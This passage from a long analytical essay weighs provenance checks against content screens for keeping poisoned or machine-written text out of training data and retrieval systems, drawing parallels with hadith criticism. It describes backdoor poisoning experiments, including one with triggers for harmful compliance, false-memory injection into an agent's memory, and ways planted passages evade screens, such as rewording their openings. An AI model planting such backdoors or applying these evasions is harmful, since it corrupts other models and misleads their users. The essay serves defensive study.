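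Likelihood methods do even worse on Chinese text. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), with the false-alarm rate set at 1%, one such detector was right 58.5% of the time on fully machine-written text and 52.5% on text that a model had lightly rewritten, where guessing would give about 50%. According to the paper, accepting more false alarms cannot restore a signal that editing has removed.

People who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and more predictable phrases, which can lead perplexity detectors to misclassify their work as machine-written. In 2023 Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. The best current detectors are evidently much more accurate. A false-positive rate near zero over 9,687 documents makes a strong bias unlikely against any group that wrote many of them, but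 it doesn't rule out bias against a group that wrote few.

A detector calibrated on test data can give more false alarms on real web pages. Visokay and colleagues set the open version of Pangram to give 1% false alarms on test data, but it flagged 4.5% of real English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of those in English and another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering them. The commercial version flagged only 2 of 20,100 pre-2022 pages, but it was too expensive to use on a sample of 5.1 million.

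### Measuring machine-written text on the web

Visokay and colleagues' estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text depends on correcting for these errors. If p is the true share of machine-written pages, a detector will flag:

flagged share = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Rearranging this gives:

p = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

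Suppose a detector with a recall of 72% flags 20% of pages. If its false-alarm rate is 4.5%, the true share is about 23%. Wrongly assuming the 1% rate from the test data would give about 27%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, which estimates error rates separately by language, page length and kind of site, and combines Pangram with Binoculars on English pages.

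The false-alarm rates come from tests on 30 Common Crawl snapshots from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web. This avoids the critics' circular reasoning, because the evidence that people wrote those pages is the archive's date rather than another detector's output. By contrast, when Desai and colleagues tested models on 1,000 recent news articles, they could compare the results only with Pangram's classifications. The models agreed with Pangram on 93–98% of the articles, but nobody knows which was right about the rest.

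A date inside the text is weaker evidence than the archive's date, since a model can write any date. On texts that a model had written from a person's ideas, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35% when it cited an early date as a sign of human authorship. Such mistakes were probably uncommon, because changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents altered at most four of its verdicts on the prose.

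Visokay and colleagues also checked whether their detectors made the same mistakes. Pangram and Binoculars raised false alarms independently on human pages, but they tended to miss some of the same machine-written documents, which would make the 24% figure slightly too low. The researchers left the commercial version of Pangram out of the calculation because its misses overlapped heavily with the open version's, so including both would have counted the same evidence twice.

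The corrected estimates vary by language, type of site and date. About 33% of English-only pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text, compared with 17% of pages with no English. The non-English figure is less reliable, because more than half of those pages were in languages the researchers had no test data for. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

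Visokay and colleagues summarise other counts, which measured different things. Russell and colleagues ran a detector on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025 and found AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at newly published articles in English and found that the machine-written share jumped at first, then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. The share across the whole web can still rise while the share among new articles stays level, because new pages gradually replace or outnumber old ones. But a level share among new articles would not by itself make that rise speed up, so ordinary business pages have probably changed more than articles have.

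### Training on machine-written text

Removing all machine-written text would also remove text that developers generate on purpose, such as web pages rewritten in a clearer style, articles turned into questions and answers, and worked solutions to mathematics problems. A program can often check the final answer to such a problem, but most human writing on the web cannot be checked this way. The developer also knows which model wrote the text and what instructions it had, whereas a detector can only estimate the origin of a crawled page.

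Repeated training on model output can still do harm. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The models got steadily worse and lost the rarer kinds of content first, an effect known as model collapse.

A simplified example shows why rare content disappears first. Suppose a model learns only from 1,000 sentences, and an unusual expression occurs on average once per 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of the sentences contains it. If so, the model never learns the expression, and neither does any model trained on its output. If each new model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one, the expression has a 73% chance of having disappeared by the fifth round.

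The expression could not disappear from the training data if the original sentences stayed in. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in every round, the models deteriorated much less. Later in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two methods, replacing the old data in each round and adding new data to it. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace the old. If the data accumulate, the original error is multiplied by 1 + ¼ + ⅑ + …, a sum that never exceeds about 1.64.

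The web is closer to the second case, since Common Crawl still has its pages from before 2022 and most current pages are not machine-written. Visokay and colleagues' figures imply that the share was about 11% in January 2025, just after the cut-off for Olmo 3's web data. But a developer's choices can turn accumulation into replacement. The Olmo 3 team kept the latest version from each cluster of near-copies, so if a site's owner had lightly edited an old page with a chatbot, they would have discarded the human version. Visokay and colleagues write that the risk of collapse depends on how developers weight such text in training. The experiments from 2024 suggest that gradual loss of variety is a more realistic worry than sudden failure, at least while developers keep the older pages.

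### Naming the author

A detector can sometimes identify the lab whose model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models which lab each text came from. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight labs, the best score was 35%. Opus 5.5 usually mistook texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. The researchers suggest that this could be because some labs train their models on other labs' output. If so, a text's style may reveal whose writing the model learned from instead of which model wrote it.

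Models can also name a text's author without searching the web or choosing from a list. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. It named at least one author of 46% of new scientific preprints and the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

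Identifying a writer from text works only for people whose writing the model has probably already learned from. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but of none of the 91 stories by unknown authors. The method would therefore be much more useful for unmasking a well-known columnist than for identifying a stranger who plants comments under a new username. The stranger could also have a model rewrite the comments, which Desai and colleagues found gives partial protection.

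It is also hard to prove a document's origin from a resemblance in style. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI. Drafts or a record of the story's editing might help settle such a dispute, but running a similar detector would add little.

Knowing who wrote a document does not establish why they wrote it or whether it is true. The Facebook posts about 180 arrested arsonists date from 2019–20, so people almost certainly wrote them, and a perfect detector of machine-written text would not flag them.

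## Whose knowledge is the standard, and how many errors are tolerable?

A screen could reject the posts about 180 arrested arsonists by comparing them with police figures, and few people would object to that standard. Choosing a standard is often harder. Al-Bukhari rejected the hadith that names the first three caliphs in advance because, as Brown puts it, he "knew" that the Prophet had appointed no successor. Shi'ites believe that the Prophet appointed Ali, so a Shi'ite critic could apply al-Bukhari's rule, that a report must fit the known facts about the succession, and reject the statement al-Bukhari relied on.

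### Recoil and charity

Sunni scholars wrote rules for judging the content of hadiths from the eleventh century onward. In *The Rules of Matn Criticism: There Are No Rules*, Brown (2012) argues that the same scholar might uphold these rules in theory but ignore or even reject them in practice. Brown considers content criticism inherently subjective, so some scholars affirmed hadiths that others rejected.

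According to the review by tahawi, Brown contrasts two reports on how Muslims should treat a hadith. Under the first, they should reject a hadith that makes them recoil, and under the second, they should look for a charitable interpretation. Al-Dhahabi's work fits the first, since he often rejected hadiths for their content, while that of Ali al-Qari (d. 1606) fits the second.

One hadith on which scholars split this way says that the Prophet dreamt he saw God as a beardless youth. Prominent scholars called it a blatant forgery because it gives God a human form. Brown recounts that al-Qari replied that dreams are symbolic, so the meaning was sound, and that there was wide room for interpretation. Almost any forgery could probably be defended this way. But a critic who relies on his own sense of shock will reject anything unfamiliar, including true reports.

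Critics disagreed in this way long before they had written rules. Ibn Mahdi refused to transmit a hadith that forbids voluntary fasting in the second half of Sha'ban, the month before Ramadan, because, according to a sounder report, the Prophet had fasted then. Ibn Hanbal and Abu Dawud saw no conflict. The ban might, for example, apply only to people who start fasting in the middle of the month.

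Modern science gave readers new reasons to object to the content of hadiths. Rashid Rida, a reformer who died in 1935, rejected a hadith in which the sun prostrates itself. Scholars had traditionally accepted it as authentic, and its wording and chain had not changed, but its readers had learned a different astronomy. Yusuf al-Dijawi, who died in 1946, strongly opposed this kind of interference by human reason.

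### The gold tooth

In the dispute over the gold tooth, Ibn Hibban took the Prophet's ban on gold for men to include a replacement for a tooth damaged in battle, while al-Dhahabi and Ibn Hajar replied that prosthetics were an exception.

They may have been thinking of another hadith, in Abu Dawud's collection. A man called Arfaja lost his nose in battle and had a silver one made. It began to smell, so the Prophet told him to get a gold one. In *Jami al-Tirmidhi*, al-Tirmidhi adds that several scholars braced their teeth with gold and that this hadith supports them. Both collectors died more than seventy years before Ibn Hibban, so he could have known the hadith.

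Anyone who accepts the hadith about the nose has little reason to object to the report about the tooth. But al-Tirmidhi also says that the hadith about the nose is known only through Arfaja's grandson, so a critic who uses it to judge the content of the other report is trusting one man's transmission.

Answering Ibn Hibban's objection also doesn't show that the report about the tooth is genuine, because its transmitter, Aban, could have invented a story consistent with Islamic law. Al-Dhahabi, who was usually readier than most to reject a hadith for its meaning, defended only the meaning of this one.

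Ibn Hibban read another statement just as broadly. The Prophet told Muslims not to copy his long fasts, because God gave him food and drink. Ibn Hibban concluded that God would never have let him go hungry, and so rejected every report in which the Prophet ties a stone to his stomach to ward off hunger. He suggested that the original word was *hajaz*, the end of a loincloth, and not *hajar*, a stone. The two words differ by one dot in Arabic script. He also remarked that a stone does not ward off hunger. A less literal reader could take the Prophet's statement to apply only to those fasts, and accept both it and the reports about the stone.

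### Judgement without rules

Tahawi agrees that critics had no fixed rules, but denies that their verdicts were arbitrary. Long experience gave them working rules that they perhaps could not put into words. Ibn Rajab, a fourteenth-century scholar, wrote that critics had a specific way of judging each hadith but no universal principle. Al-Shafi'i once said of a legal question that he could recognise a difference but not explain it.

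This defence is reasonable, since most native speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. But we can check a native speaker's judgement against those of thousands of others, and the judgements nearly always agree. Ibn Mahdi and Ibn Hanbal, who had as much experience of hadiths as anyone, disagreed about whether the two reports on fasting conflict, so one of them must have been wrong. Trained judgement could still be reliable for most hadiths, but it helps least with the disputed ones.

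Critics can also limit subjectivity by separating the unlikely from the impossible. They may disagree about whether a gold tooth is unlikely, but a square circle is impossible whoever is judging. Brown credits this distinction to Khalil Mulla Khatir, a contemporary scholar, though tahawi points out that Mustafa al-Siba'i, who died in 1964, had already made it.

The distinction matters because good evidence can overcome unlikelihood but not impossibility. Suppose that a chain of a certain quality is 1,000 times as likely to accompany a true report as a false one. The critic multiplies the odds that the report is true by 1,000:

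| Critic's view before examining the chain | Probability after examining it |
|---|---|
| 1 chance in 100 that the report is true | 91% |
| 1 chance in 10,000 | 9% |
| Impossible | 0% |

The first two critics have the same evidence and both reason correctly, but one accepts the report and the other rejects it. Their disagreement comes from what they believed beforehand, so no rule about chains can resolve it. If a critic treats something unlikely as impossible, even the best chain can't change that critic's mind.

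### Out-of-date knowledge

A developer who screens documents against a database faces the same problem with discoveries. In the early 1980s, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium caused many of them, and in 2005 they won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. A screen based on the textbooks of 1980 would have accepted the prevailing explanation. It would have rejected both Marshall and Warren's work and a planted article that blamed ulcers on tap water, because neither claim was in the database, and the developer would have needed evidence from patients to tell them apart.

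A model judge might also mistake an accurate article about ordinary news for fiction. If its training data ended in 2024, for example, it has no record of the dispute over the Caine Prize in October 2026. The developer can update the judge, but the updates have to come from recent documents, which also need screening. Someone has to accept the first reports of a new fact on grounds other than agreement with the old database, usually trust in whoever published them.

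Standards also vary from place to place. Brown imagines a professor in the United States who claims to have had a great dinner at a dog meat restaurant. The students would think this was a disgusting joke, but the professor might have just flown in from China.

### Dialects and quality filters

A quality filter also has a standard, the writing its developers chose as good examples. Older studies found that these filters can disadvantage particular groups of writers. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a web collection whose developers had deleted every page containing a word on a blocklist. They found that this had removed about 42% of the documents that were probably in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of those in White-aligned English.

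In 2022 Gururangan and colleagues imitated the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and tried it on American high school newspapers. The filter favoured newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not match the factual accuracy of news sources, so accuracy does not explain this preference.

Those results don't give the error rates of current filters, which use different examples. Olmo 3's classifier was trained to give higher scores to text that resembles chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. A page in a regional dialect probably resembles these less than a page in standard English, even if both give the same correct advice about roses. But this is an inference from the classifier's design, and a filter's overall removal rate is not enough to confirm it.

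Visokay and colleagues provide more recent evidence of uneven errors. In their test, the open version of Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, wrongly flagged pages that mixed English with another language about six times as often as English pages.

### The cost of each mistake

Hadith critics had reason to fear both accepting a forged saying and rejecting a real one. In the most widely transmitted of all hadiths, the Prophet warns that anyone who intentionally misrepresents him should expect a seat in hell. But when someone questioned whether the dead could reasonably be punished for excessive mourning, the Companion Imran ibn Husayn accused the questioner of disbelief. A critic who thought it worse to reject a real saying would tend to give suspect sayings the benefit of the doubt.

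Discarding a good document usually does a developer little harm, because thousands of others cover the same subject. The harm from missing a bad one depends on how many it takes to change a model. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, attacks would get harder as models grow, because larger models need more text.

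Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents placed at random in the training text. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other half, all in the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. The researchers trained three models for each combination. They then tested whether the trigger made a model's output less coherent, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

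The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed to supply 0.1% of those tokens would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of documents also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the researchers resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. In the other, they trained a finished chatbot further so that it would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

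These were all simple backdoors, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The true threshold for the gibberish backdoor could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switch backdoor, and how much it weakened depended on how the researchers had arranged the planted documents. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so 250 is the number of documents that must get past screening.

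### A screen with 99% recall

Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a screen has a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This would be an extremely good screen:

- It catches 247.5 poisoned documents on average and misses 2.5.
- It also rejects about 1,000,000 good documents.
- Of the 1,000,247 documents it rejects, about one in 4,000 is poisoned.

Deleting everything the screen flags would remove only 0.1% of the corpus, far less than the ordinary filters do. But checking the flagged documents by hand, at a minute each, would take one person working full-time more than eight years, and that person would find a poisoned document only about once every 67 hours of work. The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in four million for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

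The loss would matter more if the false alarms were concentrated. Suppose they all fell on one dialect that made up 1% of the corpus. The corpus would lose a million of the dialect's ten million documents, or 10%, while the overall false-alarm rate remained at 0.1%.

Recall determines how many documents an attacker has to plant. If 250 must survive, the attacker needs on average:

documents to plant = 250 ÷ (1 − recall)

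To get 250 documents past the screen, an attacker would have to plant 500 at 50% recall, 2,500 at 90%, 25,000 at 99% and 250,000 at 99.9%. Raising recall from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the number the attacker must plant, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only about 10. The screen does not have to catch everything. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents, a recall of 90% would leave 250, enough for the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A recall of 96% would leave 100, which was too few.

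This calculation assumes that every planted document has the same chance of getting through. But a recall of 99% could mean that the screen always catches 99 styles of poison and always misses the hundredth. An attacker who used the hundredth style would need only 250 documents. Average recall on old attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well the screen will work against a new one.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

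The answer is different if an effect depends on the share of poisoned text. The next table shows how many documents an attacker would have to plant for a backdoor that needs 250 surviving documents and for a hypothetical effect that needs 0.001% of the corpus.

| Recall | Fixed number, any size of corpus | Fixed share, 1 billion documents | Fixed share, 10 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 250 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
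| 90% | 2,500 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

A developer can protect a model by adding more clean text if the harm depends on the share of poisoned documents in the training data, but not if it depends on their number. In that case, the extra text may bring in more poisoned documents.

The two cases may differ because adding clean text gives the model no examples of how to respond to a trigger that appears nowhere else in the corpus. A false claim about vaccines, by contrast, has to compete with all the accurate pages about vaccines. The effect of false claims may therefore depend on their share of the pages on that subject, and 250 pages could be a large share of everything written about a narrow subject such as one make of accordion.

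Graf and colleagues' results fit neither case neatly. Their higher dose of planted comments shifted every model's preferences by about the same amount, although the largest model had received far more planted text than the smallest. It looks like the share of planted text mattered, unless that shift was the largest such comments could produce. But the lower dose had more effect on the larger models, as we would expect if the number of comments also mattered.

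### The same arithmetic for a list of sources

A list of sources makes the same two kinds of error. For a list of approved sites, recall is the share of poisoned documents that come from other sites, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good documents that do. A blocklist catches only what comes from the blocked sites. These invented figures again assume a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned:

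| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Good documents lost | Poisoned documents left | Rejected documents per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content screen | 99% | 0.1% | 1 million | 2.5 | 4,000 |
| Approved list | 99% | 95% | 950 million | 2.5 | 3.8 million |
| Blocklist | 10% | 0.1% | 1 million | 225 | 40,000 |

On these figures, the approved list keeps poison out as well as the content screen does, but it discards nearly the whole corpus. The blocklist discards little of the corpus but leaves 225 poisoned documents, which may or may not be enough to create a backdoor.

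The formula for the number of documents to plant doesn't work for an approved list. Planting 25,000 documents on unlisted sites would achieve nothing, while an attacker who took over one listed site could plant all 250 there. What matters is the chance that a listed site fails. If a list has 1,000 sites and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a takeover, the chance that an attacker controls at least one is:

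1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

With ten such sites on the list, it would be 1%. A long list therefore keeps more good text but is much more likely to include a compromised site.

A developer could keep the long list and take at most 50 documents from each site. An attacker would then need five sites to place 250 documents, and the chance of controlling at least five of the 1,000 is only about 0.4%. But the limit would discard most of the good text on large sites. The calculation also assumes that takeovers are independent. If many of the sites run the same faulty software or secretly share an owner, an attacker could gain control of five almost as easily as one.

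## Tests that set provenance checks against content screens

Researchers need to run provenance checks and content screens on the same bad documents to find out which works better. Few have done this with pretraining data, probably because each comparison requires training new models. Most direct comparisons test systems that look up documents while answering a question.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, may have a memory that works the same way. The agent saves notes from each session and retrieves the ones that match a later request.

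Choosing what to admit to a retrieval collection or an agent's memory is much like choosing pretraining data. A screen that cannot recognise a false statement in an agent's memory will not recognise it in a web crawl either. But a single retrieved passage can change an answer immediately, whereas 100 documents were too few to implant Souly and colleagues' backdoor through training. A planted passage also has to resemble the question to be retrieved, which gives content screens a clue that may be absent from training documents. Provenance checks benefit too, because these collections are often small enough for someone to list every file. The program can also look up a passage's origin each time it answers, while a trained model keeps no record of where its information came from.

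### False memories

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company. The test used 120 questions about a user's past conversations. For each question, a language model wrote three short chats that stated a wrong answer. If the user had 20 Spotify playlists, for example, the false chats put the number at 15. These 360 false memories made up only 1.2% of the collection, but the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

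Aegis screens every memory before storing it. The screen checks the format, looks for passwords and personal data, applies rules to spot hidden instructions, and uses a language model to check anything from an untrusted source. In a separate test, it caught 83.2% of hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but that is for a version that lacked the language model and caught only 62% of hidden instructions. The same screen caught none of the 360 false memories.

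Karunanidhi argues that a better screen of this type would not help, because telling a false statement from a true one generally requires information from outside the text. That is surely true of how many playlists someone has. But the screen was designed to find instructions, and these memories contained none, so it was bound to do badly. A fairer test would have let it compare each new memory with those already stored. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj found faults in hadiths by comparing versions, and a similar screen could have detected that the user had 20 playlists according to one chat and 15 according to another. It still could not have determined which number was right, since people delete playlists.

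Aegis can also use a memory's origin when it decides what to retrieve. Each memory has a trust value that depends on how it arrived: 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for web pages and the output of other programs. Leaving out three other terms, the ranking works like this:

score = (similarity weight × similarity to the question) + (trust weight × trust value)

An untrusted memory therefore outranks one of the user's own if its advantage in similarity is greater than:

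margin = trust weight × 0.7 ÷ similarity weight

Aegis came with a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, so they scored 0.32 higher on similarity than the genuine evidence, well above the margin. Accuracy was 31.7%, which is not significantly better than 30%. Karunanidhi acknowledges choosing the weights by intuition.

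Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the margin to 0.544. The results then depended on what else was untrusted:

| Collection | Accuracy without ranking by origin | Accuracy with the larger margin |
|---|---|---|
| False memories untrusted, everything else trusted | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False memories and many harmless memories untrusted | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the genuine evidence untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

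The 70% figure is inflated because none of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so ranking them lower also removed distractions. In the last row, Aegis retrieved the necessary evidence for none of the 120 questions. It nearly always responded that it did not know, which is better than a false answer but of little use to the person asking.

The larger margin filtered out honest evidence more thoroughly than false memories. It removed all the untrusted evidence in the last collection, but false memories still made up 8.8% of what Aegis retrieved from the first. Unlike the honest evidence, the false memories had been worded to match the questions. Heavily penalising unknown websites could likewise exclude the Swedish rabbit breeder's page but let through a spammer's page written to suit the ranking.

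Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved memories can come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering the scores of those memories, but has not tested this. Any such method also needs each memory's source to be labelled correctly, and the label can be wrong if, for instance, an agent summarises an untrusted web page and stores the summary as its own work.

### A list of official files

Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), gives the most direct comparison. It uses a system that answers questions about official British building guidance, such as how wide an escape stair must be, from two large government volumes. The software, LightRAG, divides documents into passages and has a language model extract the things they mention and the relationships between them, and write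 a short description of each.

The main test planted five false passages for each of 72 questions. These passages disputed where a requirement applied. Another 78 questions had no planted passages. Yingyan He tried three defences, separately and in every combination:

- A file list ranked passages higher if they came from a registered official file whose hash matched. It also lowered the rank of passages that looked unusual.
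- A table of 145 correct values, taken from the official text, removed relationships that contradicted it.
- An answer check used a language model to test whether the cited passages supported each sentence of the answer. If they did not, the system told the user to consult the original document.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
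|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| File list | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Table of correct values | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |

The file list was clearly the best defence. The answer check does well in the first column only because an attack fails whenever the system refuses to answer. With all three defences on, no attack succeeded, but the system refused about 80% of the targeted questions and answered only 16.7% correctly.

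Both content tests failed for reasons that would also apply elsewhere. The table covered about half of the questions, and it contained numbers, while the planted passages disputed when a rule applied. The answer check compared answers with the passages they cited, which could be false. Without the file list, this check tended to be more confident about wrong answers than right ones, because the planted passages supported the wrong answers.

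The file list kept every planted passage away from the language model, yet a few attacks still succeeded. In two of these cases, Yingyan He examined everything the model had received and found the false claim in descriptions that LightRAG had written when it first processed the planted documents. Because LightRAG merges material from several sources, the descriptions did not record where a claim came from. The list filtered passages only after their content had spread into these descriptions. To prevent this, an organisation would have to check files before processing them.

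Pretraining pipelines that use a model to rewrite documents could have the same weakness, because blocking a site after the rewriting would leave its claims in the new text.

The list also gave no way to distinguish a planted document from a genuine new one. Yingyan He added a real 2026 amendment and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 when the amendment was on the list, and 17 when it was in the collection but not on the list. Leaving the amendment off the list did not seem to lower the score, but only because its wording had leaked through the descriptions, as the planted claims had. With the leak fixed, the list would probably block the amendment as well.

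Checking content does not help much here either, because a forged amendment can look just like a real one. In three trials without a defence, Yingyan He planted notices of an invented amendment, and all 18 answers repeated the false value. A typical answer correctly gave the width of a stair as 800 mm in the 2019 edition, then added that a 2026 amendment had changed it to 900 mm. A table of correct values would contradict the forged amendment, but it would also contradict a genuine one until someone updated the table. The obvious solution is to ask the government department whether it issued the document.

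These results favour provenance checks, but they came from very favourable conditions. The list contained two files from one publisher, and the questions were about what that publisher had written. A developer screening web data has billions of pages and usually no publisher who can settle what is true.

A smaller comparison in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) found almost no difference. It tested a small language model with several filters, and lower scores appear to be better. When half of the documents were poisoned, the model scored 0.117 with a source filter, 0.157 with a content threshold and 0.110 with no filter. When 10% were poisoned, even a filter given labels for the bad documents did worse than no filter. These differences are inconsistent and are probably noise.

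### Screens that use content alone

Other researchers have reported much better results for content screens. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combined three, none of which considers a document's origin:

1. The system retrieves 50 passages, sorts them into three groups by meaning and keeps the largest group. It uses a different model for this from the one that retrieved them.
2. It rejects any passage whose opening words closely match the question.
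3. It asks a language model to answer the question from memory, then removes passages that strongly contradict that answer.

By default, the system uses the last screen only when the other two disagree. On three standard question sets, this setup reduced the share of successful attacks from 64–87% to 3–14%. The share of correct answers rose from 13–33% to 58–76%, compared with 74–82% without an attack.

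Most of this improvement came from the second screen, which alone cut successful attacks from 67% to 4% on one set of questions. It worked because the planted passages began by repeating the question. When Bin Munir and colleagues reworded those openings, the screen caught almost none of the passages, and the search program still retrieved nearly all of them. The attacks then succeeded 45% of the time with no defence, 32% with the first two screens and 15% with all three. The third screen added 16 to 19 seconds to each question.

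Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found the same weakness in other screens. They rebuilt RAGuard, a published content filter, and tested it on planted passages from earlier research. It missed 19.1% of them. When they deleted only the telltale opening, it missed 76.3%, and the search program still retrieved 93% of the passages.

In another test, they removed a difference in length between planted and genuine medical passages. One of their own detectors, which had caught every planted passage before the change, now missed 98.6%. Its AUROC was still 0.953, so it usually rated planted passages as more suspicious than genuine ones, but most of their scores had fallen below the threshold for rejection. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that a screen will reject the right documents. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms reduced the misses to 32.1%, but a developer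 would first need to know that the poison had changed.

The third screen in *TRIS* tests what a passage claims, but only against facts the model has learned, so it could not have checked how many playlists a user had. Bin Munir and colleagues also tried ten questions about events after the model's training, and the screen kept every passage because it could not judge them. This avoids rejecting true news but also lets false news through. Their study explicitly excludes the poisoning of training data.

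### Learning from a few confirmed examples

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) did test training data, though with images instead of text. They used a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, including 500 photographs that attackers had altered slightly. The altered images looked normal and had correct labels, but a model trained on them would misclassify one chosen image.

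Their method needs only 22 examples that someone has already checked: two clean images from each category and two poisoned ones. A separate model turns every image into an embedding, and the software compares each unchecked image with the 22. More similar examples get more weight:

suspicion = weight of the poisoned examples ÷ weight of all the examples

Suppose the two poisoned examples have a combined weight of 6 and the 20 clean ones a combined weight of 4. The image's suspicion score is then 0.6, and the software removes anything that scores 0.5 or more.

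In every version of this test, Han and colleagues found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images while removing no more than 2% of the collection. The attacks worked in 15–100% of trials before the removal and in at most 5% afterwards. Between a third and a half of the removed images were harmless, giving a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.5% to 1%.

The method was less successful in other tests. On a larger collection with 200 categories, it found only about half of the poisoned images, but this still reduced successful attacks from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoor attacks, it reduced the success rate from 90–94% to 13–46%. When the researchers picked the clean examples at random instead of taking equal numbers from each category, the software removed several times as many harmless images. An entire category is likely to look suspicious if none of the clean examples come from it,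 and the same could happen to a dialect.

The two poisoned examples came from the same attack as the other 498, so the results do not show how well the screen would work against an undiscovered attack. Someone also has to identify those two. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of images like these. Tracing where the images came from might be a better way to find a few, and the content screen could then look for the rest. Ibn al-Qayyim derived his marks of forgery in much the same way.

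### Hadith grading as software

Raja proposes a more formal way to combine the two kinds of test, borrowed openly from hadith scholarship. The method is for systems in which several programs build up a store of knowledge. One program might extract text from a book, another turn it into an article and a third answer questions from the article. Raja uses the term "narrator" for each program, the original source and anyone who edits the material.

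Each narrator gets one of four grades in each subject: reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. The grades are separate because a model may be good at dates and bad at equations. A new version of a model starts without a grade. The chain for a claim can be graded no higher than its worst narrator, and a chain with a missing step counts as weak. Agreement from an independent chain can raise the grade, but not if all the chains are weak.

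A separate program, the content critic, compares the claim with what is already in the store. The system then decides what to do:

| Chain | Content agrees | Content contradicts | Critic cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: complete, every narrator reliable | Use | Ask a person | Use with a warning |
| Fair: complete, but a narrator is ungraded or only acceptable | Use with a warning and look for corroboration | Hold for review | Hold for review |
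| Weak: a weak narrator or a missing step | Hold and look for corroboration | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| Forged: a rejected narrator | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The top row differs from traditional practice. When early hadith critics found an unacceptable text with a sound chain, they tended to conclude that the chain was faulty after all. Raja leaves the chain's grade unchanged and asks a person to investigate. This is sensible, because a contradiction does not always mean someone made a mistake. In an earlier trial on physics textbooks, the system found 19 contradictions, all between statements that were true in different circumstances. For example, one book gave momentum as mass times velocity, while another gave a different formula for light, which has no mass.

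The bottom row is the strictest, since it excludes even true claims if they come from a rejected narrator. A hadith critic would have treated a known liar the same way. But an unreliable program is not a liar, and most of what it passes on may be correct.

Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from two physics textbook series. The test simulated two programs that extract text and two models that process it. Each introduced errors, such as changed digits or missing negatives, at a different rate. The system used 30% of the claims to grade these four narrators and the rest to test the grades.

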